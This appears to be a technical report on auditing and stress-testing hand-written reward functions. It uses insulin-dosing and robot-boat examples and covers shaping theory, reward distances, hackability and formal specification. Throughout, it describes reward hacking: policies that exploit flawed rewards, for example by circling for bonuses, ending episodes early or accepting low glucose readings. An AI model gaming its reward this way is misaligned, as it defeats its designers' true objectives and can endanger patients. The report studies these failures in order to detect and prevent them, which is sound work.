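# Auditing and stress-testing hand-written reward functions in safety-critical reinforcement learning

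## What a hand-written reward function is and what an audit of it examines

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to maximise a number, which a reward function computes. The rules of a board game supply this function, with a point for a win and nothing for a loss. Driving, medicine and robotics have no such scoring rules, so engineers often write a formula or program that adds points for progress or a healthy reading and subtracts them for a collision or an overdose. This is a hand-written reward function. Training pushes the system towards whatever behaviour scores highest, including behaviour the engineers never had in mind, so they and anyone who has to approve the system have reason to examine the function itself.

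Blood glucose control is a convenient example because its reward formulas are short and the stakes are clear. People with type 1 diabetes cannot produce insulin and have to dose it. Too little insulin leaves glucose high, which does damage over years, and too much drives glucose low, which can lead to coma or death. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017) attributes the difficulty of writing a reward for this task to the conflict between those two dangers. *End-to-end Offline Reinforcement Learning for Glycemia Control* (2023) notes that the task has no predefined reward, and *GUIDE* (2026), which covers a later system for the same disease, reports that there is still no universally accepted formulation.

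### Basic terms

At each step the learner observes a state, takes an action and receives a reward. In the insulin controller that Fox, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control*, trained on simulated patients, a step lasts five minutes, the state holds the past four hours of glucose readings and insulin doses, and the action is the next dose. The policy is the rule by which the system chooses actions. One complete run is an episode, and the sequence of states and actions in it is a trajectory. The return is the sum of the rewards along the trajectory:

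$$G(\tau) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{\,t-1} r_t$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Because meals vary and sensors are noisy, the same policy can produce many different trajectories. Training maximises the expected return, which is the average return over those trajectories.

The discount factor can change which behaviour scores best. Fox and colleagues set it to 0.99, so over a day of 288 steps the last reading counts for less than 6 per cent as much as the first, and a penalty of 10 at the end of the day counts for about 0.56 when viewed from the start. In *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023) treat the undiscounted sum as the correct measure for tasks with a natural end, but they note that nearly all the driving papers they read discount anyway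 because it helps training.

Safety-critical work often adds a second hand-written signal, a cost function, which counts unsafe events. Designers then set a limit on the total cost instead of folding the danger into the reward. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the version for episodes of fixed length. Let $\bar{R}(\pi)$ be the total reward, without discounting, that a policy $\pi$ earns in an average episode, $\bar{C}(\pi)$ its total cost in an average episode, and $\kappa$ the limit. The problem is then:

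$$\max_{\pi}\; \bar{R}(\pi) \quad \text{with} \quad \bar{C}(\pi) \le \kappa$$

The limit applies to the average, so a single bad day may exceed it if enough good days make up for it. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, contrast this with an instantaneous constraint, which must hold at every step and which engineers often enforce with a separate safety filter because learning it is hard. They also explain that a standard solution method subtracts $\lambda$ times the cost from the reward and adjusts $\lambda$, the penalty per unit of cost, until the policy meets the limit. An engineer who writes a fixed penalty into the reward chooses $\lambda$ and accepts whatever amount of harm results, whereas one who sets a limit chooses the amount and lets training find $\lambda$.

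### True, proxy and learned rewards

The true reward is the objective that the designers, or the people affected, actually want served, whether or not anyone can write it down, and the proxy reward is the one the system trains on. The gap between them depends on whose objective counts. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained glucose controllers on a medical risk score, then judged them by the expected cost of treatment, as a patient short of money might. Larger models lowered the risk but used so much more insulin that the treatment cost more, which a doctor could still call a success. Researchers call it reward hacking or specification gaming when a system raises the proxy in a way that lowers the true reward or fails to raise it.

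Some proxies are learned reward models rather than formulas. In these, a neural network fits a scoring rule to data, commonly to people's choices between pairs of outputs. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book on training language models, contrasts a learned judge with a program such as a unit test. Learned reward models are hard to inspect. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, found that they often rely on incidental features of their environment, and that the tools meant to reveal this often highlight irrelevant changes in the reward.

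Anyone with the source code of a hand-written reward function can see what it computes. *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025), which uses a language model to write reward programs from demonstrations, calls rewards in code "inherently interpretable and verifiable". The rest of this report examines a similar claim about code that people write, namely that they can audit a reward because they can read it. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) agrees that reward programs are interpretable but adds that their reliability depends on whether the code, variables and features capture the task. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) treats both learned and programmed rewards as imperfect stand-ins for the true objective. It defines misspecification as a failure to preserve the true objective's order of preference,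 which nobody writes into the code directly.

### The reward channel

The formula is also only one part of the reward channel, which runs from the world to the learner. The channel has four stages, each with its own faults: sensors, computed features, reward code and the number delivered.

An audit starts with the sensors. Fox and colleagues model a glucose monitor that reports values from 40 to 400 mg/dL. A patient at 25 and a patient at 40 produce the same reading, so a reward computed from the reading is the same for both. Their rule for ending an episode applies below 10 or above 1,000 mg/dL. Those values lie outside the monitor's range, so the rule must use the simulator's record of the patient, which a pump in use would not have. A difference between the observed and true reward that depends on the state is called reward corruption, and theorists have a formal model of it.

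Features are quantities that a program computes from raw signals, such as average speed or time in range. One simple fault in a feature is a unit error. Fox and colleagues score glucose with the Magni risk function, which is lowest near 139 mg/dL, and use the negative of the risk as the reward. *Diabetes Lifestyle Medicine Treatment Assistance Using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the same constants but states glucose in mmol/L, a unit about 18 times as large. The error may be only in the text and not in the code. If the code did use mmol/L, every ordinary reading would fall far below the curve's lowest point, and the reward would keep rising as the patient's glucose rose.

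A single misplaced bracket in reward code can change which states the function favors. Fox and colleagues print the risk as $10\,(c_0 \log(b)^{c_1} - c_2)^2$ and state that it equals 25 at both 70 and 280 mg/dL. With natural logarithms, the printed formula gives about 553 and 1,087. *Flexible Blood Glucose Control* (2025) moves the bracket so that $c_0$ multiplies the whole difference, and prints $c_0$ as 3.5506 instead of 3.35506. This version does give 25 at both points. The earlier formula is very likely a misprint, since the curve that Fox and colleagues plot has the intended shape. As printed, however, it puts the lowest risk at a glucose level of about 3 mg/dL, which is fatal. Many readers could miss the bracket, but evaluating the formula at 70 and 280 mg/dL exposes the error.

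The reward that reaches the learner may differ from the one the reward code produced. *Basal Glucose Control in Type 1 Diabetes using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) began with a penalty of 10 for glucose readings below 30 or above 300 mg/dL, then limited all rewards to the range from −1 to 1 to make training more stable. This reduced the penalty for a severe low from the equivalent of ten readings in the best band to the equivalent of one. The paper reports the change, but training software can make the same change automatically after the reward code has run, and the written formula then no longer describes the trade-off. *Avalon-M1* (2026), which reports on tool-using agents trained in 147 environments, describes routine log checks for two simpler faults in how rewards are delivered, namely rewards that were not finite numbers and results accepted after an episode had ended.

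### The code, the ranking and the policies that maximise it

A reward audit examines the reward function itself, independently of any one trained policy, by reading, calculation or testing. It can cover the code, the code's ranking of trajectories, or the policies that score highest under the reward function. Audits of these three can reach very different conclusions.

Suppose that engineers reward an insulin controller with +1 for each five-minute glucose reading in range, which *Interpretable Language Model for Closed-Loop Type 1 Diabetes Control* (2026) takes to be 70 to 180 mg/dL, and −10 for each reading below it. High readings score nothing. Two policies produce these results over a day of 288 readings:

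| | In range | High | Low | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 200 | 88 | 0 | 200 |
| Policy B | 260 | 25 | 3 | 230 |

Policy B has the higher return, although it sends the patient low three times and policy A never does. The engineers may have thought that a penalty ten times the size of the reward would prevent this. With a penalty of $p$, policy B's return is $260 - 3p$ and policy A's is still 200, so policy A ranks higher only when $p$ exceeds 20. Policy B gains 60 readings in range, or five hours of good control, for three low ones, which is 20 for each low reading. The −10 is written in the code, but an auditor has to calculate the 20 from the behaviours being compared, and another pair of policies would give a different figure.

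Published weights are no easier to judge by eye. *Provable Offline Reinforcement Learning for Structured Cyclic MDPs* (2026) applies a penalty of 3 for time below 70 mg/dL, 2 for time above 250 and 1 for time between 180 and 250. If all the high readings in the example fall in the milder band, policy B again scores higher, at −34 against −88 for policy A. *Interpretable Language Model for Closed-Loop Type 1 Diabetes Control* sets a penalty of 15,000, but it applies only to predicted levels at or below 39 mg/dL, so three readings of 60 would never trigger it.

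Different code can also give the same ranking. *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (Jenner and Gleave, 2022) uses this to rewrite a reward into a simpler equivalent that people find easier to understand. A well-known theorem on reward shaping (extra reward that guides learning and does not measure the outcome) identifies additions that leave the best policies unchanged. In the example, adding 1 to the reward for every reading raises both returns by 288 and does not change their ranking.

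That holds only because every day has 288 readings. If an episode can end early, adding a constant to every reward can change the ranking. The reward that Fox and colleagues wrote is never positive, so a controller could raise its return by ending the episode early, which happens when the patient's glucose reaches a dangerous extreme. To prevent this, they added a penalty of 100,000 for such endings. This is large enough, because the penalty on the corrected curve for any reading between 40 and 400 is at most about 84, and even an endless series of such penalties, discounted at 0.99 per step, totals about 8,400. When they later adapted trained controllers to new patients, they removed the penalty for ending early and instead added 100 to every reward, so that each further step adds to the return. *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses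 the same hazard with a final penalty that grows with the time remaining. An auditor who has the formula but not the rules for ending an episode cannot work out the ranking.

Even a complete ranking of policies doesn't determine which one training will find. If the engineers raise the low-reading penalty to 25, policy A now beats policy B by 200 to 185. But if some policy C can keep 240 readings in range with 47 high and one low, it earns 215, and training will favour it over both. Whether policy C exists depends on the patient's body, the sensor and the pump, and whether training reaches it depends on the learning algorithm, none of which are in the formula.

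Replacing the penalty with a limit can also give an unexpected result. Suppose the limit is an average of one low reading a day, which policy A satisfies and policy B breaks. If only these two policies are available, the best permitted choice is to run policy B one day in three and policy A on the others. This gives an average of exactly one low reading a day and an average return of 220, but the patient still has three low readings on every third day. Kushwaha and colleagues note that constrained problems can require such randomised solutions. Their method would settle here on a penalty of 20 per low reading, at which policies A and B tie.

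### Kinds of evidence

Several kinds of evidence bear on whether reading a reward function is enough, and each has limits. A proof covers every reward and environment that meets its assumptions, but it cannot establish that a particular car or pump meets them. Audits of published rewards, such as Knox and colleagues' audit of driving papers, find faults in formulas that researchers have used, but a fault in a formula does not show that a trained system will act on it. Studies of designers can show how mistakes get in, though the tasks have to fit into a study session and the participants may not resemble a safety team. In controlled experiments, researchers can vary model size or training time and hold the rest fixed. Pan and colleagues found phase transitions this way, in which behaviour changes suddenly and true reward falls sharply as systems become more capable. However, experimenters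 usually plant the faults themselves and must declare some formula to be the true reward, often a benchmark's reference reward. A stress test is a deliberate search for trajectories, environments or amounts of optimisation under which the reward favours bad behaviour. Trials of testing methods measure how many faults such a test catches, but they can count only faults that someone already knows about. Reports from systems in use describe real consequences, but without the reward code, logs and training settings, an outsider can seldom tell whether the reward caused them.

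## What can be proved about how a reward ranks behaviour

The insulin example compared a few policies by arithmetic, but a proof can cover every policy at once. Some proofs relevant to reward audits establish which edits to a reward are harmless. Others quantify how far two rewards disagree, or bound the damage from training on the wrong one.

### Potential-based shaping

A reward that arrives only when a task is complete gives a learner little guidance, so designers often add smaller rewards along the way. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a kind of addition that leaves the best policies unchanged. The designer gives each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and adds this amount to the reward for every move from $s$ to $s'$:

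$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Over a run through the states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_N$, nearly all of the additions cancel:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{N-1} \gamma^i\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{i+1}) - \Phi(s_i)\big] = \gamma^N\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

Each intermediate state adds its potential when the system arrives and subtracts the same amount when it leaves, so these terms cancel. If the run never ends and $\gamma$ is below 1, $\gamma^N$ shrinks to zero and only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains, which does not depend on the actions taken. Every policy's expected return therefore shifts by the same amount, and the whole ranking stays the same whatever potentials the designer chose.

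A bonus without this balance can change what the system learns. In lecture slides on the theorem, Klassen (2016) describes a bicycle that moves along a row of four positions. It loses 1 point for each step between them and earns 100 for the final move to the goal. Suppose the designer adds 3 points for each step towards the goal and nothing for a step away. A step forward then earns 2 points and a step back loses 1, so a round trip earns 1. Without discounting, a bicycle that shuttles back and forth forever scores more than one that finishes. Klassen quotes Randløv and Alstrøm, whose simulated bicycle in 1998 circled its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres because they had rewarded it for driving towards the goal and not punished it for driving away. Assigning the four positions potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 fixes the bonus. A step back then loses 3 more points, so a round trip loses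 2, as it did without the bonus.

Without discounting, a potential-based bonus sums to zero around any loop of states, so an auditor can test for this fault by adding up the bonus around one. A bonus of 1 whenever glucose moves towards 110 mg/dL, with no deduction when it moves away, fails this test, and a controller could collect it repeatedly by letting glucose swing up and down.

In episodes that end, the term $\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)$ does not vanish, and the system's actions affect which state the run ends in. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two final states. The first has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and the second has no reward and a potential of 1,000. The shaped rewards for reaching them from a state with zero potential are $100 + 10\gamma$ and $1{,}000\gamma$, so the second is larger whenever $\gamma$ exceeds 10/99, or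 about 0.1. The remedy is to set the potential to zero at whichever state the run ends in, including when a time limit ends it. Grześ had earlier suggested setting only the last shaping reward to zero, but found that this fails because the potentials of the states just before the end can also differ.

The same condition explains why adding a constant to every reward can change a ranking. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) points out that adding a constant $c$ is potential-based shaping in a run that never ends, with $\Phi = c/(\gamma-1)$ in every state. If the run can end, the potential must drop to zero when it does, so the shaping reward for the last move must be $c/(1-\gamma)$ instead of $c$. For the 100 points that Fox and colleagues added to make survival worthwhile, this final reward would be 10,000 at their discount factor.

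*Policy invariance under reward transformations* also proves a converse, that any other kind of addition may lead to worse policies unless the designer knows more about the environment. A bonus that fails the test may still be harmless in the environment at hand, but the designer cannot tell this from the formula alone.

### Changes that leave the ranking intact

Three changes to a reward preserve its ranking of all policies in a given environment with finitely many states and actions: shaping, multiplying every reward by the same positive number, and moving reward between an action's possible outcomes without changing the action's average reward. If two rewards differ in any other way, they rank some pair of policies differently. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) states this result, which an earlier paper had proved.

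The effect of shifting reward between outcomes is easy to misjudge because it depends on how likely each outcome is. Suppose a dose leaves a patient's glucose at 90 or 60 mg/dL with equal probability. A reward of 0 for 90 and −10 for 60 averages −5, as does a flat −5 for both, so the two rewards rank policies identically for this patient. For another patient, whose glucose falls to 60 four times in five, the averages are −8 and −5, and the ranking can differ. Limiting rewards to a fixed range, as one of the insulin studies did, does not generally preserve the ranking.

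Two rewards can also share the same best policy but rank the other policies differently. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) describes all the changes to a reward that preserve only the optimal policies. Gleave and colleagues show why it is risky for rewards to match only on the best policy. Suppose the user prefers state A to B and B to C, but the reward ranks them A, C, B. The system still goes to A, so watching it in its original environment would not expose the fault. If A later becomes unreachable, the same reward sends the system to C, the worst of the three.

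### Distances between rewards

Most pairs of rewards are neither equivalent nor opposite, and a distance measures how far apart they are. Subtracting one formula's values from the other's will not do, because doubling a reward changes all its values and none of its ranking. Gleave and colleagues therefore standardise both rewards first. Their distance is called EPIC, for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, and it involves no training. It begins by removing any shaping:

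$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

The capital letters inside the brackets stand for states and an action drawn independently from distributions the auditor chooses. If someone has shaped the reward, the potentials in the average cancel those in the first term. EPIC then takes the correlation $\rho$ between the two standardised rewards over a chosen sample of transitions and converts it to a distance, $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$. Equivalent rewards are at distance 0, opposite ones at 1 and uncorrelated ones at about 0.71.

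The distance limits regret, which is the return lost, as measured by one reward, when a system follows the best policy for the other. Gleave and colleagues prove that the regret is at most

$$\frac{16\,K\,\lVert R_A\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\;D_{\mathrm{EPIC}}(R_A,R_B)$$

where $\lVert R_A\rVert_2$ is the size of the first reward and $K$ is large if the sample gives little weight to transitions that the best policies make. With a uniform sample, $K$ can be as large as the number of states squared times the number of actions. For 100 states and 5 actions that is 50,000. If the rewards lie between −1 and 1, have size 1 and carry a discount factor of 0.99, the regret cannot exceed 200 in any case, and the bound improves on this only when the distance is below about 0.0000025. A sample close to what the best policies do would tighten it, but computing those policies is the expensive step that EPIC is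 meant to avoid.

EPIC takes no account of how the environment behaves, so its bound also applies to environments nobody has tried. But its calculation includes transitions that cannot happen, such as a fall in glucose from 300 to 60 in five minutes. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, object that this tests learned rewards outside their training data, where their values are inaccurate. They propose DARD, which uses transitions the environment allows. A hand-written formula has no training data, but impossible transitions can still dominate its correlation with another formula. Calculating EPIC exactly also requires every transition, which *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) notes is possible only in small environments.

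The STARC distances, whose name is short for Standardised Reward Comparison, are tied to one environment and have stronger guarantees there. They remove shaping and differences between outcomes that leave an action's average unchanged, scale both rewards to the same size and measure the distance between the results. The distance is zero only if the two rewards rank all policies identically. Write $J_1$ and $J_2$ for a policy's expected return under the two rewards. If the second reward ranks $\pi_2$ at least as high as $\pi_1$, then

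$$J_1(\pi_1) - J_1(\pi_2) \le U\,\big(\max_\pi J_1(\pi) - \min_\pi J_1(\pi)\big)\,d(R_1,R_2)$$

where $U$ is a constant that does not depend on the rewards. This covers every pair of policies, whereas the bound that Gleave and colleagues gave covers only optimal ones. Skalse and colleagues also prove a lower bound, so a large distance guarantees that some switch between policies would be costly. EPIC cannot offer this, because in an environment where actions have no effect all policies earn the same, however different the rewards. On 49,152 pairs of random rewards in environments of 32 states, one STARC distance had a correlation of 0.856 with regret, against 0.778 for EPIC and 0.782 for DARD.

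Distances between rewards are less reliable when estimated from samples than they are in theory. Skalse and colleagues compared several hand-written rewards for Reacher, a simulated robot arm, on a scale where equivalent rewards should be 0 apart, unrelated ones about 1.41 and opposites 2. A shaped copy of the original reward, which should have scored 0, scored 0.90. A reward with a second, less important target scored 1.26, a random reward 1.38 and the reversed reward 1.71. The order is right, but an auditor who saw only the 0.90 would have concluded that a harmless edit had changed the task.

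Published guidance on interpreting STARC distances also needs checking. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) describes a STARC distance halved to run from 0 to 1 and gives 0.5 as the value for unrelated rewards. If the distance is Euclidean, unrelated rewards of length 1 are about 1.41 apart, so they should score about 0.71 after halving. Someone who relied on the 0.5 figure could mistake an unrelated reward for a nearly opposite one.

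A cruder bound applies without standardising the rewards. A lemma in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) implies that if two rewards differ by at most $\varepsilon$ on every transition, using one to choose a policy reduces return under the other by at most $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, compared with choosing by the other directly. With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.99, a rounding difference of 0.01 per step can reduce return by at most 2 points.

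These methods all need a second reward to compare with. Gleave and colleagues acknowledge that the true reward is rarely available outside benchmarks. They suggest grouping rewards that different methods produced, because they think a larger group is more likely to be correct. For hand-written rewards, this works only if the designers did not copy one another. The comparison is better justified when the second reward is an earlier version of the same code and the auditor wants to know whether an edit changed the ranking.

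### Hackable pairs

A distance gives the size of a disagreement between rewards. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask whether there is any disagreement that optimisation could exploit. They call two rewards hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies that the rewards rank in opposite orders:

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

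A tie under one of the rewards does not count. Here is a set of three policies:

| | True return | Proxy return |
|---|---|---|
| Policy X | 3 | 2 |
| Policy Y | 2 | 1 |
| Policy Z | 1 | 3 |

The proxy and true rewards form a hackable pair because policy Z has the highest proxy return and the lowest true return. If a safety filter makes Z impossible and the proxy formula stays the same, both rewards rank X first among the two remaining policies, X and Y, so the pair is no longer hackable.

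The main result is that, over the set of all stochastic policies, which may choose their actions at random, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. To see why, suppose three policies have true returns of 10, 7 and 0 and proxy returns of 10, 4 and 0, so that both rewards rank them in the same order. Now add a policy that, at the start of each run, follows the best of the three with a probability of 55 per cent and the worst otherwise. It averages 5.5 under both rewards, so it ranks below the middle policy under the true reward but above it under the proxy. To rule out such reversals, every policy must lie the same fraction of the way from the worst return to the best under both rewards, which makes the rankings identical.

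This argument uses policies that remember the first random draw. Skalse and colleagues prove the same result for policies that respond only to the current state. Their proof relies on a policy's return being linear in its visit counts, which are the expected discounted number of times it takes each action in each state. The return is the sum of these counts, each multiplied by the reward for that state and action. The result still holds when only policies that score close to the best under the proxy are considered, or only policies that are almost deterministic.

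Their example of a cleaning robot applies this to a reward that leaves something out. The owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen at 1 point each. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the bedroom and kitchen together. A proxy that counts the attic and bedroom but not the kitchen is unhackable as long as the robot makes a fixed choice of rooms. It becomes hackable if the robot can vary its choice at random. A robot that cleans the kitchen every day and the bedroom nine days in ten earns a true average of 1.9 and a proxy average of 0.9. Cleaning only the attic earns 1 under both, so the proxy ranks it higher.

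With a finite set of policies, an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward nearly always exists. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the original theorem, which fails if the visit counts of all the policies lie on a single line. It also extends the theory from rewards to simulators. Two models of an environment are exploitable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders under the same reward. This is essentially unavoidable on large sets of policies, and restricting the policies to a finite set does not always prevent it. Even a perfect reward can therefore favour the wrong insulin controller if the simulated patients differ from real ones. If small reversals are acceptable, larger ones can be ruled out by limiting how far ahead the system plans.

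Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that hackability is a strict standard and "is far from a guarantee of hacking". A reversal counts however small it is, and even if no training run would find it. It also counts if the policy that the proxy undervalues is good but has a low proxy return, which makes training unlikely to reach it. The theorems also assume finitely many states and actions, so they do not cover a pump that can deliver any dose within a range.

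### The geometry of Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains geometrically why optimising a proxy can help at first and do harm later. Each policy is a point whose coordinates are its visit counts. These points fill a region with flat faces and deterministic policies at its corners. A reward is a direction in this space, and the angle between two rewards, which is a STARC distance, measures how far their rankings differ.

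Optimising a proxy can raise the true reward at first and then lower it, even though neither reward changes. Suppose a walker is in a room where the proxy increases to the north and the true reward to the north-east, an angle of 45 degrees. Walking north raises both until the walker meets a wall that runs west-north-west. The only way to gain more proxy reward is then to follow the wall. Each metre along it gains about 0.38 metres of northward progress but loses the same amount of progress to the north-east, so the true reward falls. Karwowski and colleagues found such a rise followed by a fall in 19.3 per cent of experiments on small artificial environments with randomly generated rewards.

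Stopping training early can provably prevent the true reward from falling. The method needs an upper limit $\theta$ on the angle between the proxy and true rewards. Training stops when the proxy's gain per unit of distance moved falls below $\sin\theta$ times the greatest possible rate. This threshold is half the greatest rate for 30 degrees and 87 per cent of it for 60 degrees. In the room example, the angle is 45 degrees, so the threshold is about 71 per cent and the walker stops at the wall.

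The walker stops there even if the true reward lies to the north-west, also 45 degrees from north, where following the wall would have gained about 0.92 metres for every metre walked. Because the rule guards against every true reward within the angle, it gives up gains under most of them. In the experiments it prevented every fall in true reward but lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the environment. If the real angle is larger than $\theta$, the guarantee no longer holds. When the true reward is hard to evaluate, Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from expert judgements.

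*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw et al., 2024) argues that the unhackable standard is too restrictive to be useful, and that a definition should separate reasonable proxies from rewards unrelated to the task. It starts from a reference policy, such as the dosing routine a clinic already uses. A proxy qualifies if it correlates with the true reward over the states and actions that this policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy produces a policy with less true reward than the reference policy. A proxy can therefore qualify and still lead to a worse policy when optimised. For example, if the clinic's patients never fall below the glucose monitor's lower limit of 40 mg/dL, a reward computed from the monitor can perfectly match one computed from their actual glucose, but this correlation does not show whether the proxy would penalise a controller that takes a patient to 25 mg/dL.

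Wang and colleagues offer a looser account for large models, the Proxy Compression Hypothesis. It holds that a single score hides differences between behaviours, and that optimisation finds the easiest behaviour that scores well. The hypothesis is a framework for organising cases, and no theorem supports it.

### Auditing without a true reward

An auditor who has no written true reward cannot calculate the distance, angle or correlation between it and the proxy, but can still test for shaping and compare two versions of the code. People who cannot write down a true reward may also agree about particular cases. If clinicians agree that policy A in the insulin example, with no low readings, is better than policy B, with three, then the reward with a penalty of 10 is hackable under any true reward consistent with their judgement. One misranked pair is enough to prove a fault, though a reward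 that ranks every pair on a finite list correctly may still have one.

Suppose the engineers raise the penalty for a low reading to 25, which ranks A above B, but the clinicians would set it at 40. A policy change that adds 30 readings in range and one low reading then raises the proxy return by 5 but lowers the true return by 10. Any penalty other than 40 misranks some trade of this kind, provided a policy exists that makes that trade.

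Agreeing on a range for the penalty is enough to limit the loss, even if no one settles on the true reward. If the clinicians say only that the right penalty for a low reading is between 20 and 50 points, the proxy's penalty is at most 25 points too small. Among policies that average no more than one low reading a day, choosing by the proxy can then lose at most 25 points a day in true return, equivalent to about two hours in range. This limit assumes that only readings in range and low readings matter. It no longer holds if the clinicians also care about the amount of insulin used, which the formula omits.

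## Formal specification and verification

The distances in the previous section compare one reward with another. An auditor can also compare a reward with a formal specification, which uses a language with exact rules to define which trajectories are acceptable. Formal verification means proving that a mathematical model of a system has some property in every case the model allows. Engineers can try to verify the reward code, the match between the reward and a specification, or the trained policy, but a proof about one of these does not verify the other two.

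### A dock and a keep-out zone

Suppose a robot boat has to reach a dock and never enter a keep-out zone. Its reward pays 100 for docking and subtracts 10 for entering the zone, with a discount factor of 0.95. The short route takes 10 steps and enters the zone at step 5, and the safe route takes 14. If the reward at step $t$ counts for $0.95^t$ of its value, the routes are worth:

$$\text{short: } 100(0.95^{10}) - 10(0.95^{5}) \approx 52.1 \qquad \text{safe: } 100(0.95^{14}) \approx 48.8$$

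(This discounts every reward one more time than the formula in the first section, which does not change any ranking.) The best policy therefore crosses the zone, and would do so for any penalty up to about 14.4. If the safe route took 20 steps, this threshold would be about 31.

An engineer could prove that this code never rewards entering the zone and that the reward at each step lies between −10 and 100. These sign and bound checks concern one step at a time, and a solver can do them by searching for an input that breaks the property. Monotonicity checks, which test whether the reward only rises or only falls as some quantity grows, work the same way. A monotonicity check would have caught the misplaced bracket in the insulin formula, because the misprinted risk rises across the monitor's whole range when it should fall until about 139 mg/dL.

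The boat's reward passes all these checks and still favours crossing. The map and the discount factor, as well as the code, determine whether its best policy obeys the rule. A poorly trained controller might depart from that policy, taking the safe route at a penalty of 10 or crossing at a penalty of 15.

### Temporal logic and its numerical form

Linear temporal logic, or LTL, builds statements about whole trajectories out of simple facts about each step. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, explain its main operators: G for "always", F for "eventually", X for "at the next step" and U for "until". The boat's task is:

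$$\mathsf{F}\,\text{dock} \;\wedge\; \mathsf{G}\,\neg\text{zone}$$

The safe route satisfies this formula, but the short route and waiting outside the zone forever do not. The formula contains no weights, so saving time cannot make up for a crossing. A system that learns from the formula tries to maximise the probability of satisfying it.

Signal temporal logic adds time limits and measured quantities, and it gives each trajectory a score, called its robustness. *SAFE-SMART* (Sanano, An and colleagues, 2025) uses it to check a simulated racing car against rules such as "speed always stays below 900 metres per minute". A positive score means the trajectory satisfies the rule by some margin, and a negative score means it breaks the rule. In the usual definition, the score for "always" is the smallest margin over time, the score for "eventually" is the largest, and the score for "and" is the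 smaller of its two parts' scores.

Suppose the boat counts as docked within 1 metre of a marker. A run that stays at least 2 metres from the zone and stops half a metre from the marker has margins of 2 and 0.5, so it scores 0.5. A run that goes 3 metres into the zone and then docks scores −3. A run that safely avoids the zone but stops 4 metres from the marker also scores −3. A metre inside the zone counts the same as a metre outside docking range, a weighting that whoever chose the units may never have considered.

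### Reward machines

A reward machine is a small automaton that determines which reward applies. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) defines it by a finite set of states, rules for moving between them when events occur, and a reward for each move. A separate labelling function detects the events. In one example, a robot receives 1 point for delivering coffee to an office, but only if it breaks no decorations on the way.

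The boat needs a machine with three states: "clean", "crossed" and "finished". It starts in "clean" and moves to "crossed" if the boat enters the zone. Docking gives a reward of 100 from "clean" and 0 from "crossed", and moves the machine to "finished". The short route is now worth 0, the safe route is still worth 48.8, and there is no penalty to tune.

A reward computed from the boat's position alone couldn't do this, because the boat's position at the dock doesn't show which route it took. The learner must observe both the machine's state and the boat's position, and ordinary algorithms then apply to the pair. The machine's memory is finite, so it can't, for example, keep an unlimited count of visits to a place. The machine also depends on the labelling function. If that function samples the boat's position once a second, a fast boat could cross a corner of the zone between samples and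 still be recorded as "clean".

### Tasks that no Markov reward expresses

A Markov reward depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves that some tasks have no such reward. Its simplest example is "always move in the same direction" on a grid where the state is the robot's position.

A Markov reward cannot express some requirements that depend on past behavior. Suppose a boat must pass two gates on the same side, either left or right, and the side it takes does not affect its later position or timing. A Markov reward assigns one number to each side of each gate. Whatever those numbers are, left-left and right-right together earn exactly as much as left-right and right-left together, so the two acceptable routes cannot both earn more than the two unacceptable ones. A reward machine that records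 the first side can reward the acceptable routes more than the unacceptable ones.

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) shows that, in general, a set of policies can be the complete set of best policies for some Markov reward only if it consists of every policy that picks, in each state, from that state's permitted actions. Therefore, no Markov reward makes playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability the only best policy.

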